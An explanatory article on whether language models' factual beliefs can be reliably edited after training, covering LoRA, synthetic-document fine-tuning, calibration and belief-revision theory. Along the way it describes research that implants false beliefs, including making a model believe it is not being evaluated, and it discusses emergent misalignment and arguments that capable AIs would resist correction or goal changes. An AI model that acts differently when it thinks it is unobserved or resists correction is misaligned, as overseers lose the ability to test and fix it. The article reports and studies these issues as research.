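# Whether factual beliefs in language models can be reliably edited or corrected after training

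## What belief, confidence and editing mean for a language model

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and their output contains many factual claims, some of them false and some outdated. Knowledge editing is the attempt to change what a trained model treats as true about a particular subject without training a new model from scratch.

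Developers want to edit models' beliefs to repair and update them, and safety researchers want to do so for experiments. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) give the example of a model that believes it is not being evaluated when it is, which lets researchers see how it behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test. For both purposes, the edit has to change more than the model's wording.

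### How a model comes to state facts

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that the program multiplies with a numerical version of the input text. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token throughout a huge collection of books, web pages and code. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next.

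A language model learns facts by learning to predict text, without anyone entering them. Text that begins "The capital of France is" usually continues with "Paris", and many other passages depend on the same fact, so weights that predict well must favour "Paris" in all of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) states that strong prediction requires factual knowledge about the world and logical reasoning. The finished model can state facts, but it has no table in which an engineer could find the row for France and overwrite it. The weights that produce "Paris" also contribute to a great many other predictions, so changing one fact can disturb others.

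Fine-tuning means further training of a pretrained model on a smaller and more deliberate set of examples. Developers use it to turn a predictor of text into an assistant, for instance by reinforcing answers that are helpful and accurate. Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a great deal of memory, so researchers who implant facts often use a cheaper variant, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product supplies the change:

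W = W₀ + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8, at which B and A together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the original matrix. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021) reports training 10,000 times fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, with results as good or better. However, a rank-8 update can change a matrix's output in only eight independent directions. When a LoRA run fails to shift a belief, the small size of the update is one possible cause.

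### A working definition of belief

Belief here means a claim that a model consistently acts on across questions and tasks. This definition implies nothing about inner experience. Sutradhar and Roger likewise count a model as believing a fact if it behaves as if it does.

"Consistently" is the most important word in this definition. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the true figure is 350°F). They then asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that answers 450°F when asked for the temperature but writes 350°F into the oven's code has learned to repeat the claim without consistently treating it as true.

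Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether nine models are consistent enough for the word "belief" to be useful. They used 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, including a numerical probability, a plain decision and several decisions with stated stakes. Some of the prompts posed the same problem in different words. For example, a model should act when the probability p is above 1/3 whether it is told to use that threshold, offered a bet that wins two points or loses one, or told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. The bet and the error rule give the same threshold because 2p − (1 − p) is positive exactly when p is above 1/3.

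Smolin and Wilder then used some of the outputs to infer one hidden number per case, the degree of belief, and used that number to predict the other outputs. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models did much worse, and their decision thresholds changed with the wording. So "belief" describes the behaviour of capable models well, at least in these settings. However, all three settings concern an open question about a case in the prompt, not a fact that the model absorbed in pretraining, which is what most edits have to change.

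In plain conversation a model's only actions are its utterances, so when it asserts something and later contradicts it, we have no obvious evidence for which statement is the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives this as a reason to study models that act in richer environments. A model may also play-act a belief it doesn't hold. When Sutradhar and Roger put a false fact in the prompt of an unmodified model, it sometimes went along, but when it did, it almost always named the prompt as its source. They sensibly count such answers as failures, but a model that play-acts without naming its source would still pass.

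### Whose belief an edit changes

Pretraining text comes from millions of authors who contradict one another. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a small version of this, an encyclopedia in which some authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both, including the contradictions. A small network trained on 10,000 of these articles produced articles in the style of all three groups, in roughly equal shares. Its output as a whole was incoherent, but each article expressed one author's views, and a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Andreas concludes that a model trained on such a corpus has no beliefs as a whole, and that beliefs exist only for the speaker it is imitating.

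Marks and colleagues extend this simulator picture to present-day assistants. In their account, pretraining yields a model that can play many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it makes sense to discuss the Assistant's beliefs, but are much more doubtful that it makes sense to discuss the underlying model's. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the picture explains. If it is right, an edit may change what one character believes while the model still represents the old fact as true.

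*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests whether an edit's effect can depend on which character the model is playing. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 believes some claim although the claim is false. They then questioned it under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The model asserted the false claim more often when the prompt introduced it as Qwen than when the prompt introduced it as Claude. The effect was moderate, and much weaker when the falsehood could harm a user. The researchers had expected a larger effect and regard the result as negative overall. They also note that "You are Qwen3" may work as an instruction to imitate Qwen. The experiment shows that an edit's effect can depend on the character, but not that it usually does.

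A rival view treats the model as a database, a store of text for people to consult. As Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, a database has no aim of keeping its contents true or consistent, so on this view an edit changes a record rather than a belief. If related records still hold the old value, the maintainer is at fault, and a developer who wants the model to reflect the consequences of a new fact has to enter those too.

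Hase and colleagues think that neither picture completely fits a modern assistant, because training on human feedback rewards truthful and non-contradictory answers and so may give the model a view of its own. Nobody knows how far this goes, which makes failed edits hard to diagnose. The editing method may be weak, the model may be poor at keeping its claims consistent, or it may be imitating different authors in its training data.

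Even one character under one set of weights does not hold a fixed degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times from the same starting point and report a probability each time. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on the reasoning that came before them. An edit to the weights therefore changes the belief a model starts with, and a few paragraphs of reasoning can change it again.

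### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the degree to which a model treats a claim as true. Researchers estimate it from the probability the model gives to the tokens of an answer, from a percentage or phrase it writes when asked how sure it is, and from its choices when a wrong answer carries a penalty. They also look for it in the model's internal activations, using classifiers called truth probes.

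Hase and colleagues use a question about the title of Beyoncé's latest album to show how token probability and stated confidence can differ. They compare two models that could both be described as 80% confident in the answer "Cowboy Carter." One assigns that title a probability of 80% and divides the rest among other titles, so about twenty of a hundred sampled answers name a different album, and none express doubt. The other always outputs "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it."

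Suppose a developer wants the model to be 95% confident. Raising the token probability from 80% to 95% may not change the percentage the model writes when asked how sure it is. In the model with the fixed sentence, the title already has a token probability of 100%, so an edit that lowers it to 95% makes the model occasionally name a wrong album while still writing that it is 80% sure.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy over many claims. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, giving 100 answers a confidence of 70% and the other 100 a confidence of 90%. If 70 of the first group and 60 of the second are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are zero and 30 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers, which here is 15 points. A model can have zero calibration error even if its confidence does not help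 separate right answers from wrong ones. This model would if it gave every answer a confidence of 65%, because it is right 130 times out of 200. Researchers can check calibration only over a large batch of edited claims, because a single claim is simply true or false.

Studies disagree about which channel is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that the result can reverse when researchers change how they measure, even for identical answers. The channels also seem to carry different information. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence, then let them either commit the answer to a user or withdraw it. A typical rating prompt, which *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prints in full, offers ten phrases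 from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

In four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and stated confidence between 0.51 and 0.68, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that in the best models one stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief. A stated percentage may therefore be a good measure of belief in the behavioural sense but a mediocre measure of whether the answer is right.

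Choices under risk give a harder test, because there is a correct policy to compare them with. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and an abstention earns nothing. With confidence c, answering has an expected value of c − (1 − c)λ, which is at least zero when

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

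A model that is 80% confident should answer at any penalty up to 4 and abstain at higher ones. The models almost never abstained, even at a penalty of 100, where they should answer only if they are at least 99% confident. On the difficult benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 and above, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of about 51%, and its decisions matched this rule only 19% of the time.

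That seems to directly contradict Smolin and Wilder, whose strongest model came close to following the thresholds in its instructions. This may be because declining to answer goes against a general inclination to answer, as Wang and colleagues also suspect, while deciding whether to screen a patient does not. Whatever the reason, a claim that an edit has set a model's confidence to some figure means little unless we know which channel it refers to.

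### What editing covers

The methods fall into a few families. Direct weight editing computes a small change to chosen weights to update one stored association, such as the usual baking temperature for a cake. Preference tuning uses comparisons or rewards to make favoured answers more likely; its common forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) continues training on many machine-written articles, textbook passages and reports that treat a claim as true. Researchers often compare these methods with prompting, which puts the claim in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged.

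The same editing method can be used for three different tasks. Adding a new fact means teaching the model something that is not in its training data, usually because it happened after the data were collected. Implanting a falsehood means overriding something the model already has right. Correcting an error means replacing a false belief with a true one, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether models can be fixed.

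In practice, editing tasks differ more in how plausible the unedited model already finds the claim than in whether the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues sort their test claims by this plausibility. "Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in Jan 2025" is false, but no training text contradicts it, so the model treats it like a new fact. A claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law contradicts what the model has read about physics.

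Hase and colleagues complain that in almost all evaluations, researchers turn true outputs into false ones, and they cite earlier work in which falsehoods were easier to inject than mistakes were to correct. Researchers test this way because anyone can write down a falsehood, while the errors that remain in strong models concern difficult questions, for which reliable answers are hard to get. A high success rate on implanted facts may therefore overstate how well a method corrects mistakes.

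### What counts as reliable

Slocum and colleagues judge an edit by its depth: whether the model uses the claim in related contexts, whether the claim withstands scrutiny, and whether the model's internal representation of it resembles that of genuine knowledge. For a developer, reliability has to cover more than depth, and it includes six criteria that the cake example can illustrate.

1. The change takes hold. The model gives 450°F in answer to direct questions, however the user words them.
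2. Its consequences follow, so that the oven code and the bakery's budget reflect the hotter oven.
3. Confidence lands where the developer intended, whether that is near certainty or 60%.
4. The belief survives challenge, such as a user who objects or an instruction to reason from first principles.
5. It survives later training on other material.
6. Unrelated knowledge stays as it was, including the boiling point of water.

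The second and sixth criteria are in tension because someone has to decide where the consequences of a fact end. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered species. A model that learns the species is a vertebrate should revise its estimate of how likely the animal is to be venomous, but even experts could reasonably disagree about how much. One way to determine the right amount is to compare edited models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

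## The argument that beliefs resist change more than preferences

A preference is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes or kinds of answer over others, whereas to believe a claim is to take it to be true. A developer might want a model to prefer short answers, or to believe that a company has a new chief executive. The general argument that the belief will be harder to change has four premises: failed predictions correct false beliefs but not unwanted preferences, beliefs depend on one another, pretraining teaches far more about the world than later training can replace, and a capable model can work out the truth again from what else it knows. These premises come from authors with different purposes, not all of whom draw this conclusion.

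### Failed predictions correct false beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky put this premise forward in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, now publishes an edited version, *AGI Ruin*. He argued that an agent with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions and "reality hits back," giving the learning process an error to correct. A faulty way of updating beliefs also produces bad predictions, so training can repair that too.

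Yudkowsky sees no comparable correction for a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Many different rankings are internally consistent, and one that matches the developers' wishes in every test case can diverge from them elsewhere without causing the agent to make a false prediction. His example is human evolution, which selected our ancestors strictly for leaving descendants. Humans eventually reasoned well enough to reach the Moon, but they came to want things other than reproduction and invented contraception.

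Yudkowsky was explaining why an AI's abilities might extend to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Applying his point to editing assumes that the training used for an edit also corrects false beliefs, and it usually doesn't. Fine-tuning scores a model on how well it predicts the text that developers chose, without testing whether that text is true. If the documents say that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, a model that predicts 350°F has a higher loss, and the optimiser moves it towards the falsehood.

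Developers choose the training examples that express preferences as well as those that state facts, and the loss penalises unwanted answers in the same way for both. Training on these examples therefore doesn't treat beliefs and preferences differently. A difference appears when a model learns from results that nobody wrote in advance. Suppose a model falsely believes that a certain library function returns a sorted list. In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, programs that rely on this belief fail their tests, and training weakens the belief. A preference for long variable names would not affect the test results, so this training would not weaken it. The premise that beliefs and preferences differ in this way therefore holds for models that learn from outcomes, but only for facts that affect those outcomes.

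### Independent reports and copies

If training text takes the place of reality, we can ask whether training at least treats the text as evidence. Bayes' rule says how much evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A claim with prior odds of 1 to 999 has a probability of 0.1%. If ten witnesses report it independently, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 2, the reports together multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds rise to 1,024 to 999, a probability of about 51%.

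Now suppose one witness makes a report and nine newspapers reprint it. Once the first report exists, the reprints are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds double only once, to 2 to 999, which is a probability of 0.2%. Ten printed reports can therefore justify either even odds or continued disbelief, depending on whether they come from separate witnesses or from one.

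A toy model shows how gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, handles the two cases. Let a single number z set the probability of the claim, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and train on texts that assert it. The usual loss is −log p, and each text changes z by

Δz = η(1 − p)

Here η is the learning rate, which the developer picks. The formula has no term for where a text came from. If the odds start at 1 to 999 and η is 0.693, the first few texts each roughly double the odds, as a genuine report would. After ten texts the probability is 39%, whether the texts are independent or copies. A second pass over the same ten texts raises it to 85%, and further passes take it towards 100%. A person who rereads ten reports has learned nothing new, so her estimate should not change.

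Real training should improve on the toy model by giving exact copies of a passage less weight than fresh wording. Once a model can predict a passage word for word, the passage causes little loss and therefore little further change. But this reduction depends on wording, not origin, so ten paraphrases of one press release would avoid most of it.

Synthetic documents are an extreme case of many texts sharing one source. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make a small model more compassionate towards animals using 2,500 documents. One model wrote them all from a single template, filled in from lists of 50 institutions, 40 domains and eight document types. Researchers who implant facts also generate documents in bulk. Someone who knew how the 2,500 documents were made would count them as roughly one report, but they still made the small model more compassionate.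 Appeals to trusted institutions worked especially well, so a text's apparent source may affect what a model learns from it, even though the real source has no influence.

Direct edits provide even less evidence. Hase and colleagues note that a typical edit request is a bare statement such as "The Space Needle is in London", without the source or supporting evidence that a person would use to decide how far to trust it. They also see no reason why a little fine-tuning on such statements should trigger any procedure the model may have learned for revising beliefs. A model may well identify ten identical reports in its prompt as copies, but when the same reports are used as training data, the optimiser adjusts the weights without any such reasoning. Repetition can therefore change a belief much more than the evidence warrants, which makes beliefs easier to change than the argument implies but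 harder to set at the right level of confidence.

### One belief depends on others

The philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian give the classic account of this dependence in *The Web of Belief* (1978). They treat a belief as a disposition to respond in certain ways when the matter comes up. For example, a person who believes that frozen food thaws on the table leaves it there only when she wants it thawed.

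In Quine and Ullian's account, beliefs face observation "not singly but in a body." Their main example is a murder with three suspects. Abbott's alibi rests on the register of a respectable hotel, Babbitt's on the word of his brother-in-law, and Cabot's on his own claim that he was watching a ski meet. The investigator believes that Abbott and Babbitt are innocent and that one of the three is guilty. Then television footage shows Cabot at the ski meet. Her beliefs now contradict one another, so she has to give up at least one. If she gives up her belief that Babbitt is innocent, she must also give up her belief that his brother-in-law told the truth. If she gives up her belief that one of the three is guilty, she must accept that somebody else stood to gain from the death. She could also suspend judgement on both until she learns more, which Quine and Ullian find the most reasonable course.

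Hase and colleagues describe a web of belief in which core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones, though any belief can eventually be overturned. In *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, Carlson argues that this difference is compatible with the idea that observation tests beliefs together, because Quine separated questions about the web's structure from questions about how experience confirms it.

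A preference seems to need no such adjustments elsewhere. Someone who switches from tea to coffee doesn't have to revise anything she believes about either drink. But a flat Earth would contradict many other facts. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists some: how ships look on the horizon, the orbits of the planets, and the shadows from which Eratosthenes calculated the Earth's circumference. To make a belief in a flat Earth fit, an editor would have to falsify all of these as well.

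But the web only shows which beliefs would have to change together for a model to stay consistent, and a model may not be consistent. Even people accept sentences that contradict one another, as Quine and Ullian acknowledge, because the contradiction isn't always obvious. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't compare a model's answer about oven temperatures with the code it writes for an oven. So the links between beliefs may not make it hard to start changing one of them, but they may leave the edit shallow, because related beliefs can stay the same.

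Preferences are also less isolated than the coffee example suggests. In research on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, led them to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh describe these models as taking on a consistent misaligned persona, and they cite a finding that later corrective fine-tuning didn't carry over beyond chat-like settings. They trained their own model on documents about animals, and it also became more compassionate towards humans.

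In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky uses an example about beliefs to make a point about preferences. He imagines taking a system that has learned arithmetic from many problems and training it to answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The training might work on familiar problems but would probably fail on new ones. He compares this to training a very capable AI to accept human correction when its other goals give it reasons not to. The online supplement likewise argues that a capable AI will resist changes to its goals because they would make it worse at achieving them. So two of the writers who make the best arguments that beliefs resist change expect some preferences to resist it just as much, at least in systems more capable than today's.

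Beliefs and preferences still differ in a narrower way. When a fact changes, an editor can use logic and evidence to work out roughly which other beliefs should change with it. The effects of changing a preference depend instead on associations that the model learned from its training text, and few people would have guessed that training a model to write insecure code can make it hostile in conversation.

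### Pretraining outweighs later training

The LIMA paper (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026), and that alignment training then teaches the model which formats to use with people. The main evidence was that about a thousand well-chosen examples could turn a pretrained model into a good assistant. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much about the world, so the knowledge must have come from pretraining.

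Later studies looked for the change inside the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each reworking the previous layer's output. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews this research and reports that fine-tuning mainly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens, and that it changes how confidently a model responds without moving where it stores facts. The final layers matter most for following instructions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite work suggesting that fine-tuning leaves the earlier layers, which they associate with beliefs, largely untouched. They infer that training on documents should reach deeper than training on questions and answers.

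The experiment by the argument's proponents doesn't settle whether beliefs resist change more than preferences. The model they trained on documents scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, and the one they trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40%. However, the documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens (5.12 million versus 0.19 million), so the gap may reflect the amount of text. The advantage also disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

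There are good reasons to doubt the strong form of the hypothesis. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) stresses that fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that encode a model's knowledge, so it can't be a separate filter over an unchanged model. The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* notes that some supporters point to how little data adaptation needs, others to how few parameters have to change, and others to adaptation through inference-time control, without training. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a large amount of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a thousand polite conversations is also a poor test of what training designed to change beliefs can do. Slocum and colleagues replaced some established facts by training models on large sets of documents.

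Fine-tuning can also change a model's factual behaviour without giving it a new belief. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning on answers that contain facts the base model hasn't reliably learned. They rewrote the target answers for Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B to fit what each model already knew. The most effective method for factual accuracy kept a claim only if the base model could recall it consistently. It reduced made-up claims and improved how the models refused questions. They conclude that training on answers beyond a model's knowledge drives hallucination. This is a serious risk when editing a model's beliefs, because a model that learns to produce one answer it has no background for may also learn to produce others.

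Even if pretraining outweighs all later training, it gives a model preferences as well as facts. *Six misconceptions* points out that the norms and omissions of the training data shape a model before anyone aligns it, so there is no value-neutral starting point. A preference for bulleted lists may well come from brief later training and yield to more of it, but pretraining teaches a model to disapprove of cruelty just as it teaches the boiling point of water.

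### A capable model can work out the truth again

*Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities* claims that a scientist who forgot that the Earth is round would rediscover it. The belief comes from general machinery for noticing and explaining anomalies, which an editor can't remove without ruining the mind. Even if someone found and blocked the exact neurons for the conclusion, a clever person might still notice that something was wrong.

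The inverse cube law of gravity, one of the false claims that Slocum and colleagues tested, shows how such a rediscovery could happen. Under the true inverse square law, the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(1.52³), or about 1.9 Earth years, which matches its actual year. Under an inverse cube law, a planet on a circular orbit would have a year proportional to the square of its distance, so Mars's year would last 1.52², or about 2.3 Earth years. A model that remembers Mars's distance and the length of its year, and can do the algebra, could therefore reject the edit.

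A model has no similar protection against the false claim about Indonesia's BRICS application. It can't derive the country's diplomatic decisions from its other knowledge, so without access to news it can't catch the error. The same is true of most birth dates, prices, court rulings and job titles, which are the facts developers most often need to update. The protection covers only facts with consequences that the model can check against other knowledge, and only if the editor has left that knowledge unchanged.

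A model also has to reason to work out the truth, and it may not do so when it answers in a few words. Even when it reasons its way back to the inverse square law, its weights don't change, so it starts the next conversation with the edited belief. The false belief might therefore persist even if the model abandons it every time it is questioned.

The supplement concedes that someone might get a young AI, perhaps even a version of ChatGPT, to genuinely believe the Earth is flat, but it predicts that the belief will not last as the system gets better at thinking. The premise is a forecast about capable models, so instilling a false belief in a small one doesn't refute it.

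### The case that values are easier to fix in place

Beren Millidge argues for nearly the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). By capabilities he mostly means the ability to bring outcomes about, which he thinks is much harder than judging them. For example, the reward models that score answers in RLHF are often just a small layer on top of a large language model, checking a proof generally takes less work than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can usually treat it as bad and lose little, whereas a planner has no such simple rule for handling uncertainty. Millidge adds that people discuss values constantly, so a model learns them during pretraining with almost no extra work.

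If Millidge is right, models absorb values deeply from their training data, and training against those values should meet some of the same resistance as changing a fact. But much of his evidence concerns what models know about values. A model can accurately predict what people would call cruel without being inclined to avoid it, and that prediction is itself a belief about people. Millidge admits that he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in a system that learns partly by trial and error. He also warns that a system trained hard against a reward model may find answers that score well without being good.

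Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested how well reward models judge in unfamiliar situations, using 69 shifts between training and test material. By default, the reward models favoured personas that resemble internet text instead of learning to score how well an answer followed instructions. The models are three years old, and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that a small, easily trained reward model can learn the wrong standard. One explanation, from *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, is that training favours simple solutions, which helps competence carry over to new situations more than it helps good behaviour.

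Millidge compares values with the ability to achieve things rather than with single facts, so his view and the argument about beliefs could both be true. A model that learns values easily might also learn replacements for them easily. But his view does undermine the idea that preferences are a superficial layer over solid knowledge.

### What should happen if the argument is right

If beliefs resist change more than preferences, the same amount of training should change preferences more, and subsequent ordinary training on other material should bring back an old belief sooner than an old preference. A fair comparison requires that the new belief and the new preference start out equally unlikely for the model and are taught through the same kind of training. Otherwise, a difference could arise because the preference was easier to change than the belief, or because one was trained with documents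 and the other with conversations.

If the argument is right, some beliefs should also be much harder to edit than others. Belief in the law of gravity should resist editing more than beliefs about Indonesia's dealings with BRICS. Models edited to accept a false claim should start repeating it before they apply it in code or budgets, and they should abandon it more often when they reason at length or when a user objects. This tendency should grow as models become more capable.

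It should also be easier to correct an error than to implant a falsehood that is equally implausible to the model, because failed predictions and fresh reasoning both favour the truth. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which falsehoods were easier to inject than mistakes were to correct. This counts against the argument unless the falsehoods were more plausible to begin with.

Finally, the premises imply different things about whether more training helps. If old beliefs persist mainly because pretraining contained so much text about them, enough new documents should replace any of them, and the replacement should last as long as the original did. If they persist because models work out the truth again, more documents should only delay the old belief's return, and each generation of models should return to it sooner.

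## How edited models compare with rational belief revision

To judge an edit, we need to know what the model should believe afterwards, including about matters the edit request doesn't mention. Philosophers and logicians study this question as belief revision. AGM theory covers agents that either believe a claim or don't, and Bayesian updating covers agents that have degrees of confidence in claims.

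### Revising full beliefs

AGM is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published the theory in 1985. It treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains all of its own logical consequences. No person or model has such a set, and *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as an idealisation.

Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, gives a plain reading of the theory's rules. After revising by a new claim, the agent believes that claim. It believes nothing beyond its old beliefs, the new claim and what follows from them, and it stays consistent as long as the new claim is logically possible. Wording makes no difference, so two statements of the same claim must lead to the same revision. The standard recipe for revising K by a claim α has two steps:

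K * α = (K ÷ ¬α) + α

The agent removes enough of K to stop believing that α is false, then adds α and its consequences.

AGM can show that an edited model is inconsistent without determining what it should believe instead. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), which proposes an editing method, a model is edited to believe that Alice's father is Carol. The model also believes that Carol's spouse is Mary and that a person's mother is the father's spouse, but it still believes that Alice's mother is Rose. ChainEdit infers that Alice's mother is Mary and edits both facts together. But an agent could also restore consistency by giving up the rule that a person's mother is the father's spouse, since some parents divorce. Hase and colleagues quote the general advice to give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, and add that philosophers have not agreed on a standard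 for choosing them.

### Revising degrees of belief

AGM also cannot represent a claim held with 60% confidence. Bayesian theories can, and the usual argument for them is based on betting. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) describes an agent that assigns a probability of 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative. If the agent will pay those prices for bets that each return 1 if they win, it pays 1.10 and gets back exactly 1, whichever outcome occurs. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and an agent whose probabilities obey the usual axioms never faces one.

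Bayesian updating also helps make the choice that AGM leaves open. In Alice's case, how far the agent should shift its belief from Rose to Mary depends on how common it thinks divorce is. Hase and colleagues therefore use Bayesian reasoning as their standard for edits. But they list twelve problems with applying any such standard to a language model, and five of these directly concern reliability.

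The right response to evidence depends on background beliefs. The statement "all ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven," so a green apple supports it. The apple proves the statement if it is the last unseen object in the world and every raven so far was black, but it adds almost no support if billions of objects remain unseen. Two models with different background beliefs could rationally draw different conclusions from the same edit, so a strange answer after an edit doesn't prove that the edit went wrong. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had checked a model's background beliefs.

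Many edits also leave open what else would be true. If Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, we couldn't infer from that alone where they lived instead. Most edits that merely deny a fact have this problem, so a test of their consequences has no definite correct answers.

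Some edit requests are also hard to interpret because they are statements without context. For example, "Half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck" means little until the speakers agree on which expenses count. The requests also don't identify their source, so a model can't distinguish its developers' corrections, which it should accept, from falsehoods that untrustworthy users want it to adopt.

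Models may also never have learned a belief-revision procedure that an edit could trigger, because their training doesn't require them to take in news about a changing world. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and RLHF uses a fixed set of human ratings. Hase and colleagues cite counter-evidence from Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), who found that models sometimes learn more during fine-tuning from data that helps them predict later data.

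Developers can also train a model directly to revise its beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds and see which one the user preferred. They trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and another on the users' true choices. The first copy matched the ideal recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the original model was close to chance (one in three). Learning from a rational reasoner's guesses, some of them wrong, produced more rational behaviour than learning from the right answers. However, both copies revise their view of a user within a conversation, and the experiment doesn't show that changing a model's weights to add a fact would use the same ability.

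Finally, an editor has to know whether a model expresses its confidence in token probabilities or in words. Hase and colleagues raise the possibility that RLHF moves it from token probabilities to words. RLHF encourages models to express uncertainty in words, or not at all, and it has made raw probabilities less well calibrated on some benchmarks. Whichever form the editor uses, researchers have to test whether the model's confidence is coherent and, separately, whether the model acts on it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that an agent can sincerely act on stated probabilities that break the rules of probability.

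### A small world with exact answers

Hase and colleagues avoided several of these problems by building a dataset for which they could calculate the right response to every edit. They took facts about 47,000 subjects from Wikidata, a public database, and wrote them as simple sentences such as "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture." The facts cover ten relations, grouped into five pairs in which one fact makes another more likely. For example, a person's school affects their likely occupation, and their birthplace affects their likely citizenship.

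For each fact they generated ten sentences. At least six named the right object, and the others could name a wrong one. They added sentences that label claims true or false, and sentences that use "and," "or" and "not." The corpus had 204 million tokens and contained 100,000 facts. They trained a language model with 83 million parameters on it from scratch, in about five passes, and the model memorised over 90% of the facts. Because they trained it from scratch, they knew all the evidence it had seen, which outsiders can't know about a commercial model.

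The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian model fitted to the same corpus. For each subject s and relation r, it counts how often each object o appears. It starts from a Dirichlet prior, a standard starting point for estimating unknown proportions, which here has the same effect as having already seen every object once. The probability of an object is then

p(o | s, r) = (1 + c) / (K + N)

where c is the number of sentences that name the object, K is the number of possible objects and N is the total number of sentences about that subject and relation.

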